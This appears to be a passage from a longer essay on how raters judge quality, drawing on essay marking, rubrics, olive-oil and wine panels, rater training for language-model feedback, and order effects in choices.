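Licht and colleagues experimented on language models, which also have trouble with scores. When one model rated the negativity of advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons produced better measurements than these raw scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it gives one, and averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities worked better still. The probabilities apparently contained more precise information than the single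 scores.

### Comparative judgement of school essays

Researchers who study exams have also tested whether comparing is easier than scoring, with far more attention to time. In comparative judgement, examiners see pairs of essays and choose the better one in each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns their choices into a score for every essay. Supporters of comparative judgement say people are much better at comparing essays than at giving marks.

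*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) tested whether the comparing itself was responsible for the method's good results. The study used 150 English essays by secondary school students. One group of examiners had compared the essays, with about 13 comparisons per essay, and 17 other examiners had each marked them in the ordinary way. For every real comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given the same two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner. If the marks were equal, they chose at random.

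These artificial comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". In their view, comparative judgement works because several examiners judge each essay and a statistical model combines the results. When they adjusted ordinary marks for each examiner's leniency and spread, comparisons lost almost half of their advantage over single marks.

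They also found no sign that examiners who compare essays rely more on length. The examiners were experienced markers of the same exam, so raters with less training might behave differently.

Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare a pair of essays and roughly 7 minutes to mark one, but they had to make many comparisons. In total, the comparisons took about as long as having three examiners mark every essay, yet they predicted other results only as well as marks from two examiners.

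Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested a quicker way of scoring. In ordinary marking, the examiner chooses a level for each quality in the mark scheme, then an exact mark within that level. Walland and Benton dropped the second step. Examiners gave each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and one from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, and the essay's score was the sum of the two. This took 3.1 minutes per essay, while ordinary marking took 8.9 minutes per essay and comparing a pair took 3.7 minutes.

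The last column of this table is the correlation between each method's results and the students' marks for a similar essay in another exam:

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Quick levels | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Quick levels | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |

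One quick score predicted the other essay about as well as four comparisons did, in less than half the time. Three quick scores did as well as ten comparisons in about half the time. This fits Miller's result, since the quick scales had only seven and five levels, and finer marks seem to have added work but little benefit.

The differences between comparisons and quick scores were not statistically significant, partly because each method used a different set of 150 essays. The other exam's essays had also been marked in the ordinary way, which might have favoured scores. However, a follow-up study that used comparisons for those essays too found no difference.

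Two other studies had results more favorable to comparisons. Holmes and colleagues had 12 to 15 examiners per question judge 60 answers to each of three history questions. For one question, they estimated that about four comparisons per answer, taking 10.5 minutes, would match the predictive value of one examiner's marks. Five comparisons, taking 12.5 minutes, would match two examiners' marks, which might take up to 30 minutes. However, they inferred the marking time from how long examiners said they took to rank the answers. The statistical model was also close to failing with so few comparisons, so an exam board would need extra ones for safety. *Judging texts with rubrics and comparative judgement* (2017) randomly assigned judges to either score or compare the same 35 texts, and both methods took a similar time to reach a stable ranking.

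Comparing is therefore faster per text, but it does not clearly take less work to reach a given level of accuracy. The exam board AQA considered the workload in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* and answered "probably not". Its English Language exam produced over a million scripts in 2019. AQA thought each script would need roughly 20 judgements, so examiners would have to make about 10 million comparisons.

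Developers of language models, by contrast, rarely need a precise score for any particular response. In an early OpenAI project on summaries, described by Gooding and colleagues, each summary received about one judgement on average, and the reward model had to generalise from many different summaries. The number of comparisons per essay therefore doesn't apply here, but scores can probably still serve the same purpose as comparisons if someone corrects for raters' leniency.

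### How the choice of pairs can inflate reliability

Studies of comparative judgement often report reliabilities above 0.9, much higher than for ordinary marking. The usual statistic estimates how much of the variation in essays' scores reflects real differences rather than error. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend aiming for a reliability of 0.8 on this statistic instead of the customary 0.7.

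Some of the highest reliability figures came from adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match essays of apparently similar quality, because comparing a superb essay with a terrible one reveals little. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found that this method exaggerates reliability. An adaptive study of English essays reported a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 in a study with random pairs. Yet the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

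This can happen even if every examiner decides by tossing a coin. After the first round, half of the essays have won and half have lost. The software then matches winners with winners and losers with losers. After a few rounds, some essays have won every time against opponents that had also been winning, so the formula places them far above the rest. The software never pairs the top essays with the bottom ones, so no result contradicts the gap. In simulations, *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* obtained reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

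In response to the criticism, one provider made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest provider, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). A developer who picks pairs based on earlier results should be similarly wary of a reliability figure calculated from those pairs.

### Judging one attribute at a time

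Raters can score or compare responses as a whole or on a single quality. Sensory scientists score individual qualities with a method called descriptive profiling. A panel of perhaps ten people tastes a range of products and lists words for what they notice. The panel then merges words that mean the same thing, defines the remaining words and chooses a reference sample for each. After training, each member independently scores every product on every quality, usually by marking a line that runs from weak to strong. The average scores for a product form its profile.

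The panel's trained tasters measure attributes such as bitterness. The company separately asks untrained consumers which product they like, then looks for attributes that correlate with their preferences. Because the tasters aren't asked which product they like, one who hates bitter coffee can still measure bitterness accurately.

The closest counterpart for AI responses is a rubric. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, each worth between -10 and 10 points. The score is

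score = points from criteria met/total of all positive points

Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and -8 for recommending the wrong dose of aspirin. A response that only advises calling an ambulance and gets the dose wrong scores (10 - 8)/14, or about 14%. Unlike a sensory profile, the rubric includes a value judgement in every line. For example, someone had to decide that the wrong dose cancels most of the credit for advising the user to call an ambulance.

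Breaking the judgement into criteria did not remove disagreement, because doctors often disagreed about whether a response met even a single written criterion. OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met particular criteria and compared their verdicts with those of its model GPT-4.1. The model scored about 0.71 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, and it scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes that the test covers.

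Raters can also compare two texts on one attribute at a time. In Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, three people for each pair of languages compared translations into Chinese, with ties allowed. The figures show their agreement after correction for chance:

| Question | From English | From Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more faithful to the original? | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Which is more fluent? | 0.66 | 0.76 |
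| Which keeps the style better? | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Which is better overall? | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Gao and colleagues attribute this strong agreement to the format, saying that comparing on explicit criteria is simpler and less ambiguous than scoring. This is plausible, but nobody in their study scored the translations, and pilot rounds had already trained the raters to apply the criteria in the same way. The table gives little support to the idea that splitting a judgement into separate criteria makes it more reliable. Raters agreed about as well on which translation was better overall as they did on fluency, and less well on style. They also declared the fewest ties on the overall question.

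Splitting a comparison into separate attributes helps most when raters see the same things but weigh them differently. Suppose two raters agree that response A is 2 points more accurate than response B and that B is 3 points clearer than A. The first gives accuracy 70% of the weight, so she prefers A by 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. The second weighs the two equally and prefers B by 0.5 points. An overall comparison would record only their disagreement. Separate judgements show that they agree on both attributes, and the developer can then decide how much accuracy matters. This works only if the raters don't let their view of one attribute affect their judgement of the other.

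Judging each quality separately also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If raters only say that a new model is worse than the old one overall, the developer has to guess why. Separate judgments might show that the new model is less faithful but just as fluent, which suggests that the developer should investigate faithfulness first.

A list of attributes may leave out what makes a response good. A rubric for the goldfish poem might award points for rhyme, optimism and brevity. The poem that rhymes only occasionally would lose points, and its joke would earn nothing. If the rubric also awarded points for humour, a poem with an unrelated joke would get the same credit as one whose joke made it optimistic.

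Holmes and colleagues describe this problem in school exams, where marks pile up at particular points on the scale because many answers lack one feature that the next level requires. They also worry that detailed mark schemes lead teachers to teach whatever earns marks. This pressure is even stronger when a language model is trained on a rubric, because the training rewards nothing else. For the history study, the principal examiners therefore drew a looser map of what makes a good answer, including qualities that the mark scheme did not state. Examiners who ranked answers with the map agreed with one another about as well as those who used the scheme.

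Developers can avoid some of these losses by asking raters for an overall judgement as well as the separate ones. If raters repeatedly prefer responses that score lower on the listed attributes, either the weights are wrong or the list is missing an attribute, and developers can read those responses to find out which.

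## What skill a judge needs and what training adds

Comparisons are most useful if raters can recognise responses better than any they could write. Meta's researchers argued that raters can do this, much as people who cannot paint can appreciate a painting. If raters couldn't, developers would have to hire judges as skilled as the best writers and would lose much of the saving from judging.

### Recognising what you could not produce

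Recognising something is usually easier than recalling it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list, and a rater can laugh at a joke they would never have thought of. Writing also takes many good decisions in a row, whereas a judge can notice that one line spoils a poem without knowing how to fix it.

Most diners cook worse than the chef but can still judge a meal, because they are mainly judging their own enjoyment and are the best authority on that. They are much worse at telling whether the fish was farmed or whether the kitchen stored the chicken safely. The analogy supports hiring ordinary readers to judge qualities they experience for themselves, but gives little support for having them judge anything else.

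Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue in *Unskilled and unaware of it* that people who lack a skill often can't tell who has it, because producing good work and recognizing it take the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know when to write "whom" won't notice when other people get it wrong.

Kruger and Dunning's famous result is about how people judge themselves. They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. The bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but thought they had scored at the 61st.

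A less famous follow-up is more relevant to raters. Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter estimated how many questions each of five other students had answered correctly. The top students' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom students' at 0.37. The top students were off by about 1.8 questions per test and the bottom students by about 3.5.

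The main statistical objection to Kruger and Dunning's famous result is that the same pattern could appear even if no student had more insight than another. Suppose all students guess that they are at the 65th percentile, because most people think they are a little better than average. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by 22.5. Luck adds to the effect, since some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) repeated the study and found that these two factors could account for the errors without any difference in self-knowledge. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, whose argument The Psychologist summarises, object that such studies use one test score twice, to sort people into groups and to measure the error in their self-estimates.

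The grading experiment avoids this flaw because it used one test to sort the students and a separate task to measure how well they graded other people. If luck had put some students in the wrong group, the two groups would have graded more alike, so the true gap may be larger. The evidence is still thin, because there were 36 students and the result was only just within the usual 5% threshold. Grammar is also an extreme case, because anyone who grades an answer without a key has to work out the answer herself. Grading grammar is therefore more like judging an answer to the tenant's question about her lease than choosing between two poems.

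### Judging a vault without being able to do one

Judging and performing are easier to separate in sport, because people can watch vaults for years without ever being able to do one. In *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas recruited 23 licensed German judges who averaged about eight years of experience and had never been able to do a handspring on the vault. They also recruited 23 sports students who could do the handspring but had never judged gymnastics or studied the rules. Everyone saw three example vaults with their typical scores, then scored videos of 20 others from 0 to 8.

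The students' scores were about a point lower on average, but the two groups ranked the vaults similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. If the raters had compared pairs of vaults instead of scoring each one, the difference in strictness would have cancelled out.

The judges and students may have reached similar rankings in different ways. Nine measurements related to the official criteria, such as take-off speed and time in contact with the vault, accounted for 68% of the variation in the judges' scores but only 41% in the students'. The students' scores were more closely related to how much the whole movement resembled a model vault. With only 20 vaults and nine measurements, these percentages are rough.

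The experiment is decent evidence that a judge doesn't need to be able to perform the skill. However, it had no third group of people who had neither judged nor performed the vault. They might have produced a similar ranking, since it takes no training to see a bad landing. The 0.87 is also based on the two groups' averages, which agree more than individuals do.

Experiments comparing licensed gymnastics judges disagree on whether being able to do a skill helps in judging it. When 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts on the balance beam, those who could do the skill themselves judged it better. In another experiment, 35 judges rated 21 gymnasts on the vault. Being able to do the skill made no difference there, but judges with higher licences did better. If judging writing is like judging the vault, an editor who has never published a story could still be a good judge of one.

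### Expert and lay readers of AI fiction

The closest evidence on writing comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In the study, 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models from 2024 followed the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers first fine-tuned one of the models on an author's complete works.

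The 28 writers then acted as judges, along with 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and had to choose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. No writer judged her own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage:

| Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
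|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

For the prompted models, these percentages are converted from published odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. The ratio for the MFA-trained readers' first answer is 0.13, which is the odds that a reader chose the AI passage divided by the odds that she chose the human one. These two odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the first, (0.265/0.735)² = 0.13.

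General readers and MFA-trained readers came to opposite conclusions about which writing was better on the prompted passages. A developer who hired general readers would have trained the model to write more like the prompted AI, and one who hired MFA-trained readers would have trained it to write less like that.

The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their chance-corrected agreement on writing quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers. At those levels, two MFA-trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs, and two general readers on about 54%. The general readers clearly preferred the AI passages as a group, so they weren't just guessing, but one reader's choice would do little to predict another's.

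Part of the difference seems to be that the experts noticed or minded clichés more. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a prompted passage as machine-written, the less likely the experts were to choose it. Stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this effect. The effect was much weaker among general readers.

This doesn't show that the experts judged better because they could write, since they had also judged a lot of other people's prose. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) mentions that all 28 writers had taught undergraduate writing as a requirement of their degrees. Their programmes were similar, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared house style. The same paper added 131 lay judges because expert writers are not always typical of the people who buy books.

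The results for the fine-tuned model give more support to the idea that people can judge work beyond their own ability. The MFA-trained readers chose its passage over one by a fellow MFA writer 58% of the time. If their preferences are a fair guide to quality, they recognised writing better than what people with the same training had produced.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists several other studies that found a similar split, in which ordinary readers preferred AI text, in one case even to the work of canonical writers such as Shakespeare, while literary experts preferred professional writers. It also groups readers by what they seem to value. One group, made up largely of lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich language. On this account, many lay readers can recognize the qualities they care about, but they care about different qualities from the experts. The disagreement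 in the table could arise because experts are better at judging quality or because they value different things, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

### Making an olive-oil panel

Sensory scientists avoid much of this difficulty by testing candidates on the judging itself. One example is olive oil tasting, where a panel's verdict helps decide whether producers may sell an oil as extra virgin. The rules come from the International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) and *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control* (2024). Tasters do not need to know how to make oil. According to the guide, any normal person should in theory be able to do the work.

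The panel leader starts by interviewing candidates, ideally two or three times as many as the panel needs. She rejects people who show little interest, don't have time or can't express themselves clearly.

Next, the leader tests how faint a defect the candidates can smell. The leader takes an oil with a strong defect, such as rancidity, and dilutes it in a neutral oil, halving the concentration each time. The candidates smell pairs of glasses, one with a trace of rancid oil and one without, and say whether the two are the same. One pair is a placebo with no rancid oil in either glass, used to identify candidates who call every pair different. The group's threshold is the concentration at which 75% of answers are correct, which is 0.39% rancid oil in the Council's example.

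The leader then lines up 12 glasses, each 1.5 times as concentrated as the next, with the threshold in tenth place. A candidate smells them all and leaves the room. The leader takes out one glass and closes the gap, and the candidate has to come back and put the glass where it belongs. She does this for four glasses in each of four series, typically three defects and bitterness. If she misses by more than three places on any of them, she is out. Otherwise the leader squares each error and adds them up:

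Z = sum of (chosen place - true place)²

The limit is 34 over the 16 glasses, so a candidate can be wrong by about one and a half places on average. A candidate who finds the right part of the row but guesses within it has less than a 5% chance of passing. The leader mixed the oils, so she knows the right answers without relying on her own palate.

The successful candidates learn a vocabulary. In descriptive profiling, a panel draws up its own list of words, but olive-oil tasters learn an official one. Its definitions often tie a flavour to its cause. "Fusty" is the flavour of oil from olives that fermented in a pile, and "rancid" is the flavour of oil that has oxidised. A trainer can therefore show tasters what a word means instead of leaving each to imagine it.

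The Council recommends about 40 hours of training. Tasters score each oil alone, by marking a 10 cm line for each attribute, and then discuss the difficult cases with the leader. They also learn how to use the scale. For example, if a taster has to put her nose to the rim of the glass to detect a defect, she should mark it at 3.5 or below. After scoring a reference oil, she can compare her mark with the value that other panels have given it:

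z = (taster's mark - reference value)/standard deviation

The standard deviation is usually 0.7 for oils that a recognised panel has already tested. If the reference value for rancidity is 4.0 and a taster gives it 5.4, her z-score is 2, which is the warning limit. If her average z-score for a session is above 3 or below −3, she continues training.

This average detects a taster who is consistently too harsh or too lenient, but not one who is erratic. If she marks one oil 1.4 too high and the next 1.4 too low, her average is zero, so the leader needs separate checks. Triangle tests show whether a taster can tell similar oils apart, and serving the same oil twice shows whether she repeats her marks. The guide recommends a duplicate on every tasting day or every 11 tests, a reference oil about once a month, and a fuller test of competence once a year. A taster who fails must retrain before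 returning to the panel. Most of these checks are optional, though, because the Council recognises that some take a lot of time.

For an official test, 8 to 12 tasters work in silence, and the leader takes the median of their marks. She also checks how uncertain that median is:

variation = 100 × (1.25 × interquartile range)/(1.35 × √(number of tasters) × median)

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the marks. In one of the Council's examples, eight tasters have a median of 1.75 and an interquartile range of 0.7, so the variation is 13%. If it were above 20%, the panel would have to taste the oil again. This rule lets individual tasters disagree more than the 20% limit suggests. With eight tasters and a median of 3, the middle half of the marks could span 1.8 points and still pass.

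An oil is extra virgin if the median for its worst defect is 0.0 and the median for fruitiness is above zero. In a panel of eight, three tasters can therefore detect rancidity without affecting the grade. If the panel does not confirm the grade on the label, the producer can ask for assessments by two other panels, and both must confirm that grade.

### Experience without feedback

Experienced judges can be much less reliable than the olive-oil rules require. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored those three within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked,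 much as conference reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones.

The exact figures depend on the setting. Judges may recognise a repeated wine more easily if it stands out from the others, and a panel of four partly offsets each member's errors. But the repeated glasses came from one bottle, so real differences between wines can't explain the results.

One likely reason is that wine judges get a lot of practice but little feedback. A judge who gives a gold medal to a mediocre wine rarely finds out, because nobody knows what it should have won. After a thousand wines, she may have become more confident without becoming more consistent. An olive-oil taster who mistakes a rancid oil for a fresh one can find out the same day. But Hodgson did not test whether feedback would have helped his judges, and judging overall quality may be harder to teach than detecting rancidity.

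Training can improve judgement quickly when it teaches a rule that settles the question. In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Half then spent about ten minutes learning a method for solving them, and afterwards were better at telling which of their own answers had been right. Training made little difference, however, to the BMJ reviewers who had to find errors in medical papers. No single rule covers everything that can go wrong in a study, so a short course had much less to teach.

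### How developers select and train raters

OpenAI learned about rater training from two early projects on summarising text. One, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), used raters from an outside company, Scale AI. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. The raters liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple shortcuts. Copied sentences are unlikely to be false, so they look safe to a rater in a hurry.

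For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with the raters. Applicants did paid trial work and were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept applicants who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, then answered their questions in a shared chat room and continued to give them feedback. Raters agreed with researchers on about 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on about 73%. The summaries were much better than in 2019, but the models were also larger and the researchers had changed how they collected the data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to rater training.

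The process resembles the making of a sensory panel, with one important difference. The olive-oil leader tests candidates on mixtures whose order she knows, whereas OpenAI's standard was the researchers' own opinion. A developer could copy more of the olive-oil method:

| Check | Olive-oil taster | Rater of text |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Puts a glass back in a row of 12 | Picks the version of an answer without a planted error |
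| Repeatability | Scores the same oil twice | Compares the same pair again weeks later |
| Agreement | Compares her marks with reference values | Compares her choices with those of independent experts |

Since 2020, many developers have moved from training general raters to hiring people who already have the relevant knowledge, such as attorneys and physicians. One reason, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), is that reward models often already judge better than non-expert raters, so only annotations of the highest quality can improve them. The paper also says that people with the expertise to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire.

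Hiring experts changes individual labels more than it changes model rankings. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studied preference data that included MultiPref, in which ordinary online workers and screened experts judged the same responses. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, but their labels ranked the AI models identically. Disagreements about single pairs can cancel out when averaged over many pairs, and a ranking of only a few models has little room to change.

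A reward model, however, trains on each label separately, so the disagreements matter there. *Whose Gold?* also tested three AI judges, and all three agreed more with the online workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who checks an AI judge against cheap human labels could therefore overrate the judge.

Even raters with expertise and training cannot decide every pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) repeatedly found pairs too ambiguous or context-dependent for trained raters to choose between confidently. It also found that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as formatting. Clear written protocols, together with checks on the data, led to better reward models on all the benchmarks the paper used.

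For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared responses against written criteria. The researchers discarded 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus, and they report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70. If that figure excludes the discarded samples, it overstates how well the students would agree on new ones. Olive-oil panels handle difficult samples more honestly, because they have to taste the oil again when they can't agree.

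### Training people to answer as the formula assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices match the Bradley-Terry formula more closely. Developers usually try to improve the formula instead. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game.

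Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total score. But people may prefer the clip with the better decisions, even if those have not paid off yet. Suppose two vehicles start five moves from the destination, and each clip shows three moves. Vehicle A drives directly away to pick up a coin, and vehicle B heads straight for the destination:

| | Score in the clip | Moves still needed | Final score with perfect play |
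|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | -3 + 1 = -2 | 8 | -2 + 50 - 8 = 40 |
| Vehicle B | -3 | 2 | -3 + 50 - 2 = 45 |

Vehicle A scores higher in the clip, but its detour has lost it 5 points overall. The points lost this way are called regret. A reward model built on the assumption that people compare scores will treat a vote for B as evidence of what they value, and may wrongly learn that they dislike coins.

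Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to make people's choices follow an intended model. First, they showed people each clip's score or regret. Choices then followed the model closely, but this is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would not need raters. Second, they trained people to compare clips by one of these two standards, which also worked well. Third, they changed only the question they asked, which had significant effects in some conditions but not in others.

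When people had to apply their training to a new kind of task, those trained on one of the models no longer followed it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a standard and then applying it to a new task was too tiring.

Raters of chat responses rarely have to choose between score and regret, because they usually judge one complete answer. The choice could matter more for AI agents that work in many steps. A rater might see one coding agent spend ten minutes writing tests, with no visible result yet, while another produces a feature that will break the next day. She would need to know whether to reward visible progress or sensible decisions.

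### Whether training teaches the developer's view

If a developer trains raters until they agree with its staff, higher agreement may only mean that the raters have learned what the staff like. The raters in OpenAI's 2020 project kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers, so the 77% agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that either was right. Selecting raters has the same effect as training them, because people who disagree with the researchers about what makes a good summary are less likely to pass the trial.

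Training can raise agreement among raters while lowering their accuracy, for example by giving them a shared bias towards long responses. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the training had worked.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method changes how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. This fairly describes the vehicle game, where the points are fixed and a participant can learn to count them differently without wanting anything new. The claim is harder to apply to text, because if an instructor tells a rater that good answers are brief, nobody can tell whether she has learned to express her own view more clearly or has adopted the instructor's.

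Untrained raters would not give a developer their pure preferences either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they knew an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. Raters also interpret broad instructions such as "choose the more helpful response" differently, so without training, the reward model learns an unplanned mixture of their definitions.

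The objection is weakest when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the developer. If a summary gives a profit where the company's report shows a loss, a rater who learns to check the figures has become more accurate, whoever taught her. The objection is strongest for questions such as which of two poems is better, where the developer's answer has no special authority. Many instructions fall in between. For example, a developer may reasonably decide that a medical answer should put the urgent advice first, and train raters to apply that rule consistently. The raters' labels will then be a good measure of whether responses follow the rule, but not of whether the rule helps patients.

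Experts can also agree without shared training from a developer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. The paper describes a method in which a piece counts as creative to the extent that experts who judge it independently agree that it is. The experts may still share the tastes of their profession, but they did not get those tastes from the developer.

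A developer can test its own training in a similar way, by having three groups judge the same sample of pairs: its trained raters, experts who have never seen its instructions, and ordinary users. Some of the pairs should contain planted errors. If the trained raters find more errors than they did before training, they have learned to judge better. If they find no more errors but side with the developer more often on the remaining pairs, while the other two groups do not, they have mostly learned its preferences.

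## Presentation order and fatigue

Even a trained rater who knows exactly what the developer wants may choose differently depending on which response she reads first or how many pairs she has read that day. The cleanest way to study the effect of order is to use pairs of identical items, because a preference between them can't come from a difference in quality. These placebo pairs show how many people report a preference, and can also show which position they favour.

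### Identical strips, stockings and wines

Frijters ran such a test as part of his odour experiment. In some of the sets he gave people to smell, all three paper strips had the same concentration. Each of the 18 participants smelled six of these sets under each question, which makes 108 answers per question. They smelled the strips from left to right and could not go back:

| Question | Chose first | Chose middle | Chose last |
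|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the strongest? | 46 | 40 | 22 |
| Which is the weakest? | 23 | 37 | 48 |
| Which is the odd one out? | 47 | 26 | 35 |

If position made no difference, each number would be about 36, and a row as uneven as any of these would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Frijters attributed the pattern to adaptation, the loss of sensitivity to a smell during exposure to it. Adaptation makes the third strip seem weaker than the first, although they are the same. It also explains the last row. If the smell seems weaker with each strip, the middle impression falls between the other two and is the least likely to stand out. In Thurstone's model, 22 choices out of 108 correspond to the last strip seeming weaker than the other two by a d′ of about 0.5, half the usual threshold.

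A habit of picking the strip on the left would not produce these results, because people with that habit would pick the same strip whatever the question. Developers could use the same check by asking some raters which response is better and others which is worse. If both groups pick the first response, they have a habit of clicking on it, but if they call the first one better and the second one worse, they think more highly of what they read first.

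One of Frijters's results fits adaptation less well. Two strong strips should dull the nose more than two weak ones, so one strong strip among two weak ones should be easier to find than one weak strip among two strong ones. His participants were no better at finding the strong strip. He thought his estimates were too imprecise to show the difference, which is plausible with 18 people.

Nisbett and Wilson found a larger effect in the opposite direction when they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. The researchers noticed this by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the stockings. When they asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, virtually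 everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly. They suggest the effect arose because shoppers are used to looking around before they commit, so they hold off on the first items they see.

The first wine in a tasting does better. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people they would taste different wines made from one grape, then poured each person two to five glasses of the same wine. About 70% of those who tasted two glasses preferred the first. With four or five glasses, the first still did well, but so did the last, mainly among people who knew a lot about wine.

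Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with one model. A taster compares each new glass with her current favourite, and the new glass has a 30% chance of winning. With two glasses, the first wins 70% of the time. With five, the first has to win four comparisons, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, while the last has to win only one and has a 30% chance. The second glass does worst, at 10%, because it has to beat the first and then win three more comparisons. The model fits the data closely only if it also assumes that later favourites are harder to beat. The researchers also suggest that less knowledgeable tasters lacked the late advantage because they compared new glasses with their favourite less persistently. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers devised the model after seeing the results, and each group had only 32 to 44 people.

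Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) found that people at long whisky tastings outside the laboratory also favour the last glass, even after accounting for stronger whiskies tending to come later (*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*).

People also have favourite positions when they can see all the options at once. In *Choices from Identical Options*, 71% of purchases from four supermarket rows of one product came from the middle two rows, where an even spread would give 50%. A review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, finds that restaurant dishes do better at the beginning or end of a menu, multiple-choice answers in the middle of the list, and candidates at the top of a ballot. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, the cause depends on the kind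 of choice. People take the bottle that is easiest to reach, for instance, but when they have to read the options, their choice depends on the reading order. Developers therefore can't apply a correction from stockings or wine to text. They have to measure the bias in their own raters or arrange the responses so that it cancels out.

### Position, carry-over and contrast

A position effect depends only on where an item comes in the sequence, as when the second glass is at a disadvantage whatever is in it. Carry-over depends on what was in the previous glass. For example, sugar left on the tongue by a sweet wine can make a dry one taste sour. Contrast is a change in the taster's standard, as when a decent wine seems poor after an excellent one. Rinsing with water reduces carry-over but not contrast.

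A rater's memory of one response can affect how she judges the next. Suppose two responses explain equally well how a mortgage works. The second one she reads may seem clearer because she now understands the subject, or it may seem repetitive. Knowledge also carries over from one pair to the next. If she reads the correct dose of a drug in one pair, she may notice a wrong dose in the next pair that she would otherwise have missed. A false statement in one pair could likewise mislead her when she judges the next.

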